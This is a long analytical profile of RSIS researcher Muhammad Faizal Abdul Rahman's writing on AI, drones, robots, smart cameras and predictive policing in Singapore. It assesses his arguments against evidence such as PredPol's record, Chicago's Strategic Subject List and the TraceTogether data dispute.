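# Muhammad Faizal Abdul Rahman on AI in Singapore's homeland security, policing and counterterrorism

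## Who is Muhammad Faizal Abdul Rahman, and what has he written about AI and security?

Muhammad Faizal Abdul Rahman is a research fellow at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore and a former intelligence analyst in the country's home affairs service. He writes mostly short policy articles. Since 2016, many have dealt with cameras, drones, robots and artificial intelligence as tools for the police and for criminals and terrorists. Abdul Rahman is his father's name, not a surname, so the short form of his name is Faizal.

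His position has changed little over the decade. He thinks security agencies should adopt AI, provided that people still judge what the software produces and the public accepts its use. He put the first condition most plainly in *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a commentary on police analysts, where he called intelligence analysis "too critical a security function to be entrusted totally to it". The second dates from *Security Drones* (2016), where he asked the police to set rules for when and how they would fly drones, and to work public feedback into them. Faizal wrote that the state must inform and convince the public, but he proposed no vote or right of refusal, so the decision stays with the state. In August 2025, writing for RSIS about armed forces rather than police, he still put the loss of human control first on his list of AI risks to monitor.

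### From the ministry to the think tank

Before he wrote about police analysts, Faizal performed and supervised intelligence analysis in the Singapore Police Force, according to an earlier author profile, Policy Forum's *Muhammad Faizal bin Abdul Rahman*. He was also a Deputy Director in the Ministry of Home Affairs, where he handled dealings with foreign security agencies. At the National Security Coordination Secretariat, he led a team that researched domestic security trends and followed terrorism. The Secretariat is in the Prime Minister's Office, and an RSIS commentary on its creation described it as the hub of the country's new security structure. His current biography on RSIS's website also lists the 2009 police command and staff course and an undated period in the Ministry of Communications and Information, where he worked on digital security and geopolitics.

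He earned a master's degree in strategic studies at RSIS. He wrote his dissertation on the grand strategies of Al Qaeda and the Islamic State, treating cities as a jihadi battlefield.

Much of this background shows in Faizal's later writing. From the start, he is interested in cities and has an analyst's habit of asking what a database leaves out. His background is also some reason for caution, because when he argued in 2017 that AI would not displace police analysts, he was defending his former profession.

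By June 2016 he was at RSIS. In its *Introduction*, the school describes itself as a graduate school and think tank, with five research centres that work with national agencies and other partners. Tony Tan, then deputy prime minister and defence minister, established it in July 1996 as the Institute of Defence and Strategic Studies (IDSS). According to the *Welcome Message* on its website, RSIS became an autonomous school of Nanyang Technological University in January 2007. IDSS is now one of its centres.

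Faizal's first post was in the Homeland Defence Programme of the Centre of Excellence for National Security (CENS), which RSIS's *About Us* dates to April 2006. CENS studies cybersecurity, disinformation, social resilience and new technologies, according to RSIS's *CENS' Role in National Security*. He now works in the Regional Security Architecture Programme of IDSS, and his subject has changed with the move, from security within Singapore to cooperation among Southeast Asian governments.

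These institutions are all close to the agencies he advises. HCSS, a Dutch think tank, noted before a visit from CENS that the centre works closely with the National Security Coordination Secretariat, Faizal's former employer. An RSIS document from around 2010 listed the Secretariat and the Ministry of Home Affairs as users of the school's teaching and consultancy and among its major sources of funds. Faizal lectured on disinformation to senior Home Team officers in October 2021, and in 2020 he spoke at two events run by Cellebrite, which sells digital forensic tools to police forces.

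Although this does not show that anyone else decided what he wrote, it fits his tone, which is that of advice to colleagues. In *Security Drones*, for example, he called the Home Team's efforts "commendable" in the same sentence in which he warned its agencies against seeming less human.

### Singapore in 2016 and 2017

The Home Team is the collective name for the agencies under the Ministry of Home Affairs. In *What is the Home Team?*, the ministry dates the idea to 1997 and counts 11 agencies, including its own headquarters. They include the police, the Internal Security Department, the civil defence force (which fights fires and runs ambulances), border control, the prisons and the narcotics bureau. The armed forces are not part of the Home Team. When Faizal writes about "homeland security" in Singapore, he usually means these agencies.

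Faizal's early case for drones and robots starts from a shortage of manpower more than from enthusiasm for the technology. He opened *Security Drones* with an answer that Desmond Lee, then Senior Minister of State for Home Affairs, gave Parliament on 27 January 2016. Lee said the Home Team was turning to new technology, including drones, because demands were growing while manpower was tight. In *Robocops* (2016), a commentary on police robots, Faizal wrote that police forces faced "imminent manpower constraints" and would have to work to keep an adequate ratio of officers to residents.

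Singapore's density made the shortage worse. Most residents of the city-state live in high-rise public housing. In *Smart CCTVs* (2016), Faizal reasoned that urban growth puts more people, property and critical infrastructure in each precinct the police have to guard. Faizal's 2017 commentary on drones and tall buildings began from the same problem, a rising population on a fixed amount of land.

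Faizal also wrote about the threat from the Islamic State, the jihadist group that held territory in Iraq and Syria and called for attacks abroad. In December 2016 he and Remy Mahzam, a terrorism researcher at RSIS, published an outlook on the terrorist threat to Singapore for the coming year (Mahzam and Faizal, 2016). They doubted that terrorists would soon mount disruptive cyberattacks and worried more about rumours and hateful content online. In 2017 a Singaporean appeared in the group's propaganda for the first time, as Gunaratna (2017) noted in *Singaporean fighter in IS global strategy*. The fighter went by the name Abu Uqayl, and Faizal's commentary of 28 September that year is titled *Abu Uqayl: Bringing the Threat Closer to Home*.

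The government's response to this threat included SGSecure, a national campaign launched in 2016 to involve residents in preventing attacks and recovering from them. The campaign depends on goodwill, because residents who feel that the police are spying on them are less likely to report a suspicious neighbour. Faizal therefore treated earning public trust as a practical need for the police as well as a duty.

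PolCam, the police camera network, began in housing estates in 2012. In *Smart CCTVs*, Faizal described it as a key feature of both the counter-terrorism strategy and Smart Nation, the government's programme for digital technology in public life. In *PolCam*, the Ministry of Home Affairs credited the cameras with helping to solve more than 5,000 cases. A later article, Wonderwall.sg's *An Eye On Safety*, reported that the network had grown to over 90,000 cameras and had helped solve more than 7,500 crimes. Neither total shows how many cases would have gone unsolved without the footage.

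The cameras have also become more automated. In 2016 Faizal wrote that many cities were still exploring software that recognises faces, objects or behaviour. *Vigilant Guardians Safer Streets* (Singapore Police Force, December 2024) describes a search in March 2023 for a missing person with special needs. PolCam's "sense-making" software alerted officers to a possible sighting, and they found him within four hours of his being reported missing.

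### The writings in three phases

The first phase, on policing technology, ran through 2016 and 2017. It began with *Threats of Driverless Vehicles* on 7 June 2016, followed by *Security Drones* on 15 June, *SG Secure: Fathers As Potential Advocates* on 16 June, *Robocops* on 12 October and *Smart CCTVs* on 13 December.

The next year was the busiest for this subject:

- *Securing the Vertical Space of Cities*, 22 February 2017, with a longer paper on the same theme in August for the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy
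- *Artificial Intelligence: Why It Won't Displace Police Analysts*, 1 June
- *Law Enforcement* (2017), 24 July, written after the Interpol World Congress in Singapore
- *Smart CCTVs for Secure Cities* (2017), 15 August, a policy report and his longer treatment of the cameras
- *Chatbots: Friend or Fiend?*, 3 October
- *Smart Security* (2017), 14 December, on the ethics of police AI
- *Rogue Aquatic Drones*, 18 December

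Faizal also co-edited a volume for Interpol that year, *Fostering Innovation for Future Security Challenges*, with Damien Cheong, Benjamin Ang and Norman Vasu. INTERPOL (2017) gave the congress a theme of the same name. On 15 September 2017 he sat on a panel called "Artificial Intelligence For Law Enforcement: Opportunities and Challenges" at the Stockholm Security Conference, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute ran on the theme of secure cities.

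Over the next two years he wrote more about fake news, foreign interference and returning fighters, but he also continued to write about smart technology. He and V S Suguna published *Smart Prisons Protect The Public And Rebuild Lives* in March 2018. In 2019 he contributed a chapter, "Leveraging Smart Technology for Better Counter-Terrorism Intelligence", to a book on the lessons of extremist attacks. The chapter is 26 pages long, several times the length of a commentary.

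The pandemic led to the second phase of his writing, in 2020 and 2021, which dealt with surveillance and privacy. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published *COVID-19 and the Acceleration of State Surveillance* on 14 May 2020, and RSIS published *Pandemic, Technology and Privacy: How Far Will the State Go?* on 12 June. On 22 June, he returned to police robots in *Robots can Deliver Smart Policing in the Post COVID-19 Reality*.

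He then published two articles in January 2021, during the public dispute over police access to data from TraceTogether, Singapore's contact-tracing system. He wrote *Why Data, Including Those From TraceTogether, Is Vital in Policing and Keeping Singapore Safe* alone, and it appeared in the newspaper *TODAY* on 6 January. He and Teo Yi-Ling, a colleague at RSIS, wrote *Someone to Watch Over Me: Trusting Surveillance in Singapore's 'Smart Nation'*, which appeared in *The Diplomat* on 26 January. A second book chapter, "Smart Homes: Where Rogue AI and Robots could Impair Security", also appeared in 2021.

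RSIS lists no publications by him between the end of August 2021 and November 2022. He resumed with papers for IDSS, and this third phase concerns deepfakes, influence operations, and cyber and defence cooperation within the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). *Advancing Cyber and Information Security Cooperation in ASEAN* was published in January 2023.

*Deepfakes and the Dangers to National Security and Defence* (23 July 2024) and *Enhancing ASEAN Cooperation Against AI-Powered Cyber Influence Operations* (6 September 2024) are his two articles closest to AI and public security. RSIS lists Benjamin Ang, who heads CENS, as co-author of both. *Harnessing Emerging Technologies in Defence* followed in May 2025 and *AI in Defence* in August. He published *Staying Ahead of Cyber Threats for a Secure Regional Cyberspace* in April 2026 and *Securing ASEAN Cyberspace: A Case for Advanced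 Persistent Defence* in June. No title since 2022 mentions policing, so his detailed views on police AI are at least five years old, and most are closer to ten.

### What kind of evidence a commentary offers

Most of these pieces are RSIS Commentaries, signed articles of about 1,000 words. In a notice attached to the series, printed for instance with *Defending Singapore Against Foreign Interference* (2019), RSIS promises timely analysis of current issues and says the views are the author's and not the school's. The form leaves room for a claim, an example or two and some recommendations, but almost none for showing how strong the evidence behind the example is.

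Faizal builds his arguments from published material. His commentary on police analysts draws on a book about automation by Martin Ford, a report that the crime-forecasting system PredPol had outperformed analysts in Los Angeles, and a Swedish university study of AI for reading police reports. For *Security Drones* he used an American opinion poll, reported in a newspaper article, and guidelines from an association of police chiefs. *Robocops* uses a US Department of Homeland Security study and descriptions of two security robots then new to the market, one of which includes a sales line about patrols that nobody wants to do. He seldom ranks these sources, although they differ greatly in weight.

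The commentaries on drones, robots, cameras and analysts contain no data of his own from any agency, such as error rates from a camera trial, interviews with officers or cases from his years in the service. The 2017 policy report on cameras is longer, but he called it an exploratory study and noted that little had yet appeared on the subject. His experience probably shaped which problems he noticed, but readers cannot check it and he does not offer it as proof. When he reports that a system works, the claim is only as reliable as the news story or study behind it. Readers do not need access to police files to judge his recommendations, such as his argument for having a person check an algorithm's output.

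Faizal's forecasts are harder to assess because he writes that things "could" or "might" happen and rarely gives a date. Even in *Robocops*, where he called a role for robots in law enforcement "a certainty", he did not say when it would happen.

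## What does he think AI can do for the police, and what must people still do?

Faizal gives AI a similar role in each of the three police jobs he wrote about in 2016 and 2017. Robots can patrol, cameras can pick out a face or an odd movement, and forecasting software can search more records than an analyst could read. People still have to work out what a suspect intends, find out what nobody has recorded and answer for mistakes. His argument for dividing the work this way is strongest for analysts and weakest for robots, where he relied on an experiment that did not test the conclusion he drew from it.

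### Robots on patrol

*Robocops*, which RSIS published in October 2016, opens with the Dallas police killing a gunman that July by using a bomb disposal robot to carry an explosive to him. It was reportedly the first time a police force had used a robot to kill. Faizal thought the ethics of this mattered most to countries with a lot of gun violence. For countries with little crime, he took it as a sign that robots would spread to other kinds of police work.

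Faizal envisaged robots doing patrol and surveillance alongside human officers. He took the model from a US Department of Homeland Security paper, in which the robot patrols to deter crime and keep watch, and gathers information on threats so that people can decide what to do. In Singapore, Ngee Ann Polytechnic and the police had already built a prototype robot in 2012 that climbed poles to position cameras above crowds. Faizal did not expect a robot that could think for itself and had enforcement powers in the foreseeable future.

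He based his practical reason for keeping an officer next to the robot on research at Cornell University with a robot called mObi. He wrote that robot guards had no discernible deterrent effect unless a human accompanied them, at least while the robots could only watch. He appears to mean *Let's Be Honest* (2016) by Forlizzi, Saensuksopa and colleagues, five of whom worked at Carnegie Mellon University and one at Cornell. They left a tray of sweets with a "Reserved" sign in a student common area and counted who took one. In three sessions nobody guarded the tray, in three a person sat beside it, and in three the robot stood there. They never put the robot and a person there together, so the study could not show that pairing them deters people from taking sweets.

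It does give some support to the other half of his claim, that a robot alone deters little. Among people who looked at the table, 8% took a sweet when nobody was there, 7% in front of the robot and 2% in front of the person. But only 26 people took anything, and 13 of the 15 who did so in front of the robot were in a single session, so Forlizzi and colleagues ran no significance tests. They also noted that in an earlier laboratory experiment of theirs, a robot reduced cheating as much as a person did.

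The robot in the common area could not speak or respond, and one student had a friend turn it round so that he could take a cookie. The researchers think people consider whether a robot can catch them but do not feel judged by it. If that is right, a police robot with a live link to a control room might deter people better than mObi did, even without an officer beside it.

Other risks are also reasons to want an officer nearby. Faizal worried that a robot with a taser could cause a cardiac arrest, or that a fault could injure a bystander, and that the public would then ask who was accountable. He did not suggest how to divide liability among the officer, the police force and the manufacturer. He also warned that hackers could steal the personal data a robot collects, or take over the robot and use it for spying or an attack.

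His remedies are more general than these worries. He wanted police forces to evaluate the robots, study their costs and cybersecurity, retrain staff, redesign procedures and introduce the machines gradually, with feedback from residents. His model for this gradual introduction was Singapore's neighbourhood police posts, where automated kiosks had taken over desk work and left officers more time to fight crime.

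During the pandemic, Faizal argued instead that robots were useful because they could go where an officer risked infection, and he called them "smart assistants" for dangerous and stressful frontline duties, according to RSIS's summary of his June 2020 article. He described a robot car and the four-legged robot Spot reminding visitors to Singapore's parks to keep their distance, and police robots called MATAR patrolling a migrant worker dormitory and a quarantine facility. Using robots to keep officers away from danger is hard to reconcile with the rule that a robot needs a person beside it to deter anyone.

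The police were still using robots on a small scale. Shah (2020) reported that two MATAR units at dormitories could patrol their routes without supervision, in *Supporting COVID 19 Operations with Patrol Robots and UAVs*, an article on the Singapore police website. More than 3,000 officers were working on the pandemic at the time.

### Cameras that raise the alarm

Singapore already had cameras everywhere, so Faizal considered what software could add to them. In the August 2017 policy report for RSIS, he found that smart CCTV helps a small force do more, supports patrols, makes up for human limitations and helps manage emergencies. He argued that because these systems learn, the police should regard them as "partners" and not simply as tools.

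That word does not fit easily with his December 2016 commentary for RSIS, written eight months earlier. There he said the software could highlight a possible threat but could not yet assess a suspect's intent or capability. A camera might detect a bag on a station platform, for instance, but an officer would have to find out whether somebody had forgotten it or planted it.

The 2017 report names four challenges: cybersecurity, adversaries who adapt, operational surprises and overreliance on the technology. As evidence for the first, Faizal noted that hackers had broken into a police-run camera system during the 2015 Southeast Asian Games in Singapore. In February 2016, the television station of the Lebanese militant group Hezbollah said the group had hacked cameras in Israel. Faizal treated this as a claim and concluded from it only that such groups want to undermine camera systems, which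 would be true even if the hack never happened.

His remedy was a cybersecurity strategy that relied more on resilience than deterrence, meaning planning to keep working through an attack as well as trying to discourage one. He also suggested that neighbourhood watch groups look out for people trying to hack cameras from the street, though this would not stop attackers working over the internet from another country.

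As an example of adversaries who adapt, he cited Nice, where a lorry driver attacked a Bastille Day crowd in July 2016 although the city was known as the "CCTV capital" of France. The example shows that a dense camera network did not prevent one attack, but not that the attacker had outsmarted the cameras, nor does it show how many other crimes they helped to prevent or solve. Still, it is a fair warning against treating cameras as a barrier, because they can record a lorry entering a crowd but can't stop it.

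He worried that both police and residents might rely too much on cameras. Officers who trust the system may become less alert and talk less often to people on the street, and residents may grow careless about their own safety. He also mentioned briefly that cameras could change what the public expects of police presence and response. This may matter more than he allowed, because if residents come to assume that somebody is watching and will come, more cameras could create more work for the officers whose shortage justified the cameras.

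The other four remedies in the report are mostly about people:

- teach officers new skills, so that they are, as he put it in 2016, both "tech and street savvy"
- rehearse plausible scenarios to learn how the cameras fit into patrols, investigations and intelligence work
- build community partnership alongside the technology
- work more closely with private companies on camera surveillance, which raises questions of privacy as well as of policing

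The rehearsals are probably the most useful of these remedies, because they could help the police find a failure before an emergency. None of the remedies includes a threshold, such as an error rate above which the police should switch the software off.

### Why he expected analysts to keep their jobs

Police intelligence analysts study crime reports, tips and other information to tell commanders where the threats are. Faizal had done this work himself. His June 2017 commentary for RSIS answers the fear that software would take it over, and the argument goes roughly like this:

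1. AI can process huge amounts of data and find obscure patterns, but it can make sense of only some criminal behaviour. It can also go wrong in ways its makers never intended, as when the chatbot Tay learned to produce racist rants.
2. Some important facts lie outside the databases. They include a criminal's motives, incidents that nobody reported, and first-time offenders, whom analysts call "clean skins" because they have no record.
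3. Adversaries can manipulate the data that the software uses, including open sources such as social media, to avoid detection.
4. A bad assessment could therefore lead the police to deploy in the wrong way, with serious results for public safety. Someone has to question the output and combine it with human intelligence, the information that comes from people.

He made the second point to the press the same week. "The other 'sensors' are people," he said in remarks recorded in RSIS's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Fight Crime and Terror* (2017), giving the example of the SGSecure app, which lets residents report suspicious objects and incidents. Singapore had set aside $528 million for security that year, 22% of its technology budget.

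The premises are sound, but they support a weaker conclusion than the one in his title, *Why It Won't Displace Police Analysts*. They show that the police will need some people, but not that they will need as many analysts as before. Much of the missing information comes from residents and from officers who talk to informants. Once an officer has typed up such a conversation, software can read it as well as an analyst can. Informants lie, so false information is a problem with human sources too. An analyst can check the software well only if he or she has an independent way of finding out what is true.

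Faizal expected analysts' work to change, and he proposed two new roles. Some analysts would become "algorithmists", internal auditors who promote good practice in using AI and check its assessments for accuracy. Others would research the causes of crime, such as economic conditions, demographic change, terrain or events across a border. They would use their findings to add context to the software's results or suggest what it should analyse next. Analysts would also help decide which threats flagged by AI deserved an officer's time.

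The research role addresses a real weakness of forecasting software, which may show where burglaries cluster but not why. He also wanted analysts to help develop the software, citing a University of Gothenburg study on the value of their insights in training it. He did not discuss the problem that an analyst who both helped develop the software and audited it would be checking his or her own work, inside an agency that had already paid for the system.

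### Information that belongs to others

In his July 2017 commentary for RSIS, Faizal wrote that companies hold some of the data missing from police databases, including passenger information, social media and incidents they never reported to the police. He also argued that countries must share biometric data, such as fingerprints and facial images, for it to help catch criminals who cross borders. Interpol had launched a facial recognition system with industry partners in November 2016.

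He advised police agencies to make data sharing easier and safer by reviewing their laws to protect data better, simplifying the procedures for exchanging it, and being more open with partners about how they use it. Through Interpol, better-equipped forces could help cities that lack the technology or expertise.

He saw the agencies as the other obstacle. He sorted their difficulties into people (training and attitudes), process (rules for privacy and the use of data), technical matters (data protection and bias in AI tools) and relations with others affected by a new technology. A police drone, for example, concerns the aviation authority because it uses airspace, and residents may worry about their privacy. He also warned that data could overwhelm an agency in a crisis, when it had the fewest people to spare.

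In the commentary, Faizal wanted agencies to cut red tape so that they could experiment faster, because criminals adopt new tools without asking permission. He also wanted procedures to protect privacy and a framework for managing risk. These aims can conflict, since an officer who wants to try a new system may see those procedures as red tape, and Faizal offered no test for telling the two apart.

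### What became of PredPol

Faizal's main example of software that threatened analysts' jobs was PredPol, which had reportedly outperformed experienced analysts in Los Angeles. It used ten years of records on the type, place and time of crimes to mark small areas on a map where crime was most likely in the next 12 hours. Officers were to visit these areas when they had no other calls.

The claim he repeated was accurate, but the test behind it was narrow. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) summarises the trial, which took place in three areas of Los Angeles and two districts of Kent, in England. In Los Angeles it covered car theft, burglary from cars and other burglary. Crime was almost twice as likely in the places the algorithm chose as in those the analysts chose.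 Patrols guided by the algorithm reduced expected crime by 7.4%, twice the reduction from patrols guided by the analysts. The analysts had worked mainly from crime statistics and maps of past crimes, so the trial tested the ability to find patterns in old records, which Faizal thought was a strength of AI. It did not test the ability to account for motives and unreported incidents, which was his reason for thinking people were still needed.

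Everyday use was much harder to judge. The Office of the Inspector General found that officers spent 41% more time in PredPol boxes in 2018 than in 2017, while vehicle crime fell by 3%. But the department's two tracking systems recorded those hours very differently. In the Devonshire area, one system recorded 3,877 hours and the other 901. In January 2019 about 74% of visits lasted less than a minute, so many were probably cars driving past, and the most visited box contained a police facility. The office concluded that it was hard to tell whether PredPol reduced crime. In October 2019 the president of the police commission asked the Inspector General to keep monitoring the programme, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported.

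The Los Angeles Police Department dropped PredPol in April 2020. In a memo quoted by BuzzFeed News, it blamed the city's finances and the pandemic, while the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, an activist group, credited its own campaign. The police chief cited projected costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020), though the department had been getting the software free a year earlier. Both explanations may be partly right, since a programme with no proven benefit and organised opponents is easy to cut. The department did not say that the software had failed.

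The worst figures come from The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), which compared 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with the crimes later reported there in 2018. Fewer than 100 matched, a success rate below half a percent. This is partly because the software made about 80 predictions a day in a town that never had more than 22 reported crimes in a day. If each crime could match only one prediction, even a perfect forecaster making that many predictions would have been wrong most of the time.

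This does not overturn the Los Angeles trial, because nobody asked analysts to make the same forecasts for Plainfield. The Markup could also count only reported crimes, and Americans reported fewer than half of violent and property crimes to the police in 2022. Faizal had pointed out this gap in police records in 2017. The company, by then called Geolitica, was due to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking took over its customers and hired its engineers, but said it had not bought its crime-prediction code.

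On balance, PredPol's record supports Faizal's conclusion, because the software he presented as a threat to analysts disappeared without displacing them. The record also shows a gap in his remedy. In Los Angeles, a professional auditor with access to the data could not determine how officers had responded to the forecasts. An algorithmist would have had the same trouble unless the department had planned from the start to record which forecasts officers acted on and what happened where they did not.

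### Which of his limits still hold

His first premise is the most out of date, because it described the software of 2017. AI can now read witness statements, summarise case files and search video for a described object, all of which analysts or investigators did when he wrote. Because this part of his argument for keeping people depends on what software cannot do, it has to be revised every time the software improves.

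Faizal's premises about missing and false data will hold up better as AI improves. Even a better model can't analyse a report that nobody has filed. It may be better at detecting information that contradicts the rest, but a careful adversary will supply false information that is consistent with it. Faizal's case for human intelligence would have been stronger if he had based it on these two points alone.

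The Singapore police kept to his division of labour in the March 2023 search for a missing person, when officers followed up PolCam's alert. But this was an easy case for human oversight, because a mistaken sighting would only have wasted some of the officers' time. A mistake about a suspect could lead them to stop or arrest an innocent person.

Checking every alert also takes staff. If each of PolCam's more than 90,000 cameras produced one false alert a month, officers would have about 3,000 a day to dismiss. Faizal recommended the technology because the police were short of staff, and wanted people to check its output because it makes mistakes, but he never estimated how much of the staff time it saved would go to those checks.

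## What does he say police AI could do to the public, and to its trust?

Faizal worried that police AI would direct officers to innocent people, and that residents who felt watched would stop helping the police. Both worries are well founded, but his remedies are weaker because they depend mostly on officials explaining themselves and acting in good faith. In January 2021 Singaporeans learned that the police could demand data from a contact-tracing app whose design he had praised. The app worked as its makers had described, but they had not mentioned that the law already gave the police this power.

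### A camera that can follow people

In *Security Drones: Is the Singapore Public Ready?*, which RSIS published in June 2016, Faizal asked why a drone might trouble people more than the fixed police cameras Singapore already had. A drone can follow someone discreetly, he wrote, and cover a much larger area. It can also rise to the window of a high-rise flat. Singaporeans already expect some protection from being watched at home, since the windows of some light-rail trains turn opaque as they pass public housing. People also can't see who is steering the drone, which makes it easier to suspect abuse.

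He thought drones' reputation as weapons of war would make this worse. Yet he also suggested that drones could usefully carry tear gas to disperse rioters, and he did not ask how that would affect public trust.

He asked for rules on which incidents and events justified a drone, how pilots should train and operate, and how the police would notify the public. The rules for the footage would have to withstand legal and moral scrutiny. He also wanted agencies to involve residents early, through the media and grassroots groups, and to explain the trade-offs as well as the benefits. This is sensible advice, but he described the fear of mass surveillance as a misconception to be prevented. That fear could be justified, depending on the rules he was still asking the police to write.

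A Nanyang Technological University survey later partly answered the question in his title. Tan, Lim and colleagues questioned 1,050 citizens and permanent residents in 2019 and published the results in *Public Acceptance of Drone Applications in a Highly Urbanized Environment*. More than 65% supported the use of drones, whether by the government, companies or private individuals, according to Yong (2021), in *Singaporeans more accepting of drones than those in West*. Support for using drones to issue speeding tickets was 65.2%, compared with 23% in an American sample.

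Most people were ready for drones but were divided on some uses, including policing. More than nine in ten accepted drones for search and rescue, while about four in ten rejected them for speeding tickets. *Drone technology* (2021), which compared the Singapore results with American and Swiss ones, counted any acceptance rate between 25% and 75% as a lack of consensus, and crime-fighting fell in that range.

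Respondents' main worries included misuse by unauthorised people and not being able to tell whether a drone was filming. Both are close to Faizal's point about the hidden operator. Yong reported that respondents were also warier of drones in residential areas, where better law enforcement did not outweigh their concerns. That is a large exception, since most Singaporeans live in dense estates. The survey can't show what people thought in 2016, or how they would react to a police drone outside their own window.

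### From private cameras to predicted suspects

Faizal's fullest account of the risks is *Smart Security: Balancing Effectiveness and Ethics*, which RSIS published in December 2017. It starts from the problem that police are good at stopping terrorists they already know about, but often don't suspect a lone attacker until the attack is under way. If the weapon is a knife or a car, there may be little preparation to notice.

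The police therefore need to see warning signs earlier. Private security firms guard many of the places where these might appear, so Faizal wanted the firms to pass on information about possible preparations quickly. He also wanted the police to have wider real-time access to the firms' systems, "either on a voluntary or mandatory basis". This leaves an important choice open, because a mandatory scheme would in effect turn a shopping centre's cameras into police cameras, whatever its owners or customers thought.

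Faizal used the term augmented surveillance for software that predicts threats and profiles suspects. He thought it could lead to "automated discrimination", in which AI perpetuates human bias.

Programmers may build their own biases into an algorithm, which then produces false alerts and leads to wrongful arrests. His example was CloudWalk, a company in Guangzhou that had reportedly developed a system to estimate a person's inclination to crime from facial features, behaviour and movements. If the police acted on such an estimate, they would be stopping someone over a crime that had not happened, which he saw as both a legal and an ethical problem.

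Police records can also be biased, for example by race or neighbourhood, or against former offenders who have reformed. If officers have searched one neighbourhood more than others, they will have recorded more crime there, and software trained on those records will send them back. The people affected may also be unable to understand how a machine-learning system reached its conclusion.

As remedies, Faizal proposed that agencies try to find out how an algorithm works when they adopt it, rethink how they collect and use data, and rethink what they do with the results. He suggested that a prediction could lead to social development instead of enforcement.

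His remedy of studying the algorithm may not work if its reasoning is incomprehensible, as he warned it might be. Agencies could still test such a system by counting its false alerts for each ethnic group or neighbourhood, but he did not propose this. His remedies also did not limit which private cameras the police could use, or for what purpose.

### Chicago's list

Faizal cited "the reported use of an AI profiling system (Beware) by Chicago Police" as an example of biased records. He seems to have confused two systems. Beware was a product of the company Intrado, and the police in Fresno, California, were among its first users, according to ABA Journal's *This high-tech police department trawls social media, license plates*. When someone called the police to an address, the software identified the residents and gave each a threat level.

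Chicago's controversial system was the Strategic Subject List, or heat list, which ranked people before anyone had called the police. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, mentioned Beware and the heat list as separate examples of governments scoring citizens, though this does not prove that Chicago never used Beware. Faizal was writing about lists of people drawn up from past records, which fits the heat list much better.

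The department used the list to identify which people with earlier arrests were most likely to shoot someone or be shot, according to Just Tech's *CPD Decommissions 'Strategic Subject List'*, so it was not strictly a list of suspects. Open Casebook's *Chicago PD Predictive Policing* reports that the data included a person's relationships with known shooters and victims. People could therefore be ranked partly because of whom they knew.

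Chicago also tried something like Faizal's social remedy. Police officers, social workers and community leaders visited more than 1,300 people with high scores over three years, according to Upturn, an American research group. In that time the group on which the police focused grew from roughly 400 people to about 1,400. People may not see a visit as an offer of help when it comes from officers who have already given them a risk score. For Robert McDaniel, a Chicago resident on the list, the programme began with the police at his front door in mid-2013.

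The department has since decommissioned the list. This is another reason not to assume that using a prediction more gently makes it harmless, though it does not show whether the list's predictions were accurate.

### Why most alerts would be false

Faizal wrote that better-understood algorithms could reduce false alerts, but he did not estimate how many there might be. The numbers in the following example are invented.

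Suppose the police screen 5 million people, 50 of whom are planning an attack. Their software detects 90% of the dangerous people and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones, which would be very good performance. It finds 45 of the 50 but also flags about 5,000 harmless people, so about 1 in 112 of the people flagged is dangerous.

The table shows what happens when one part of the example changes.

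| Invented case | True alerts | False alerts | Flagged people who are dangerous |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 million screened, 50 dangerous | 45 | about 5,000 | 1 in 112 |
| The same, but the software finds all 50 | 50 | about 5,000 | 1 in 101 |
| The same as the first, but with a false-alert rate of 0.01% | 45 | about 500 | 1 in 12 |
| 1,000 people whom residents have reported, 10 of them dangerous | 9 | about 1 | 9 in 10 |

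Finding more of the attackers barely helps. Cutting the false-alert rate to a tenth helps a great deal, but attackers are so rare that more than nine in ten flagged people are still harmless. Such an alert could justify a second look at existing information, but it could not justify an arrest on its own.

The last row is much more favourable to AI because people have narrowed the search before the software starts. Real reports from residents would be less reliable than those in the example, and some would be malicious. Still, the example supports Faizal's belief in human intelligence more than his proposal for wider access to private cameras, because helping officers follow up a report is a far easier task for software than searching a whole population for somebody nobody has reported.

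An average can also hide discrimination. Suppose a minority makes up a tenth of the 5 million people, and the software wrongly flags 0.5% of its members, or 2,500 people. If everyone else together accounts for another 2,500 false alerts, the overall rate is still 0.1%, but a member of the minority is nine times as likely as anyone else to be wrongly flagged. Officers could check every alert carefully and still question members of the minority far more often.

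### TraceTogether

TraceTogether, Singapore's contact-tracing system during the pandemic, tested Faizal's views on trust with a simpler technology. It used a phone app or a small token to record which other users had been nearby. It made no predictions, but it raised the question of what happens when the state collects data for one purpose and the police want it for another.

Faizal had expected pandemic surveillance to last. In May 2020 he compared dismantling it to demobilising an army after a battle and hoping war would never return, according to RSIS's *COVID-19 and the Acceleration of State Surveillance* (2020).

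The next month he and his colleague Gulizar Haciyakupoglu discussed contact tracing in *Pandemic, Technology and Privacy*, a commentary for RSIS. They wrote that TraceTogether had been "designed with transparency and privacy in mind" and noted that anyone could audit its source code. But they asked what would happen if a government used contact-tracing data for forecasting in other fields, such as crime prevention.

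They imagined a country in an economic crisis. Some citizens who turn to petty crime avoid the contact-tracing app because they fear the police, so they spread the virus undetected. In another scenario, angry citizens film police officers on duty, and the government responds with more surveillance. The authors urged governments to use the technology with empathy and to uphold individual rights and privacy.

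The praise for the app overlooked the fact that police in Singapore already had the legal power to demand its records. An audit of the source code can show what the app records, but not who can legally demand those records.

In a November 2020 survey, 68% of Singaporeans had quite high or very high confidence that the government would use TraceTogether data only for contact tracing, according to CSIS's *Singapore's Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust*. Harvard Kennedy School Student Policy Review's *In TraceTogether We Trust* recounts that on 4 January 2021 Desmond Tan, Minister of State for Home Affairs, said the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations.

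Balakrishnan (2021), the minister in charge of Smart Nation, explained the next day in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* that section 20 of the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) lets the police order anyone to produce data for a criminal investigation. "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier," he said. He also stressed that the system did not record location, and that it encrypted the data on the user's device and deleted it after 25 days. By the time he spoke, 78% of residents were taking part.

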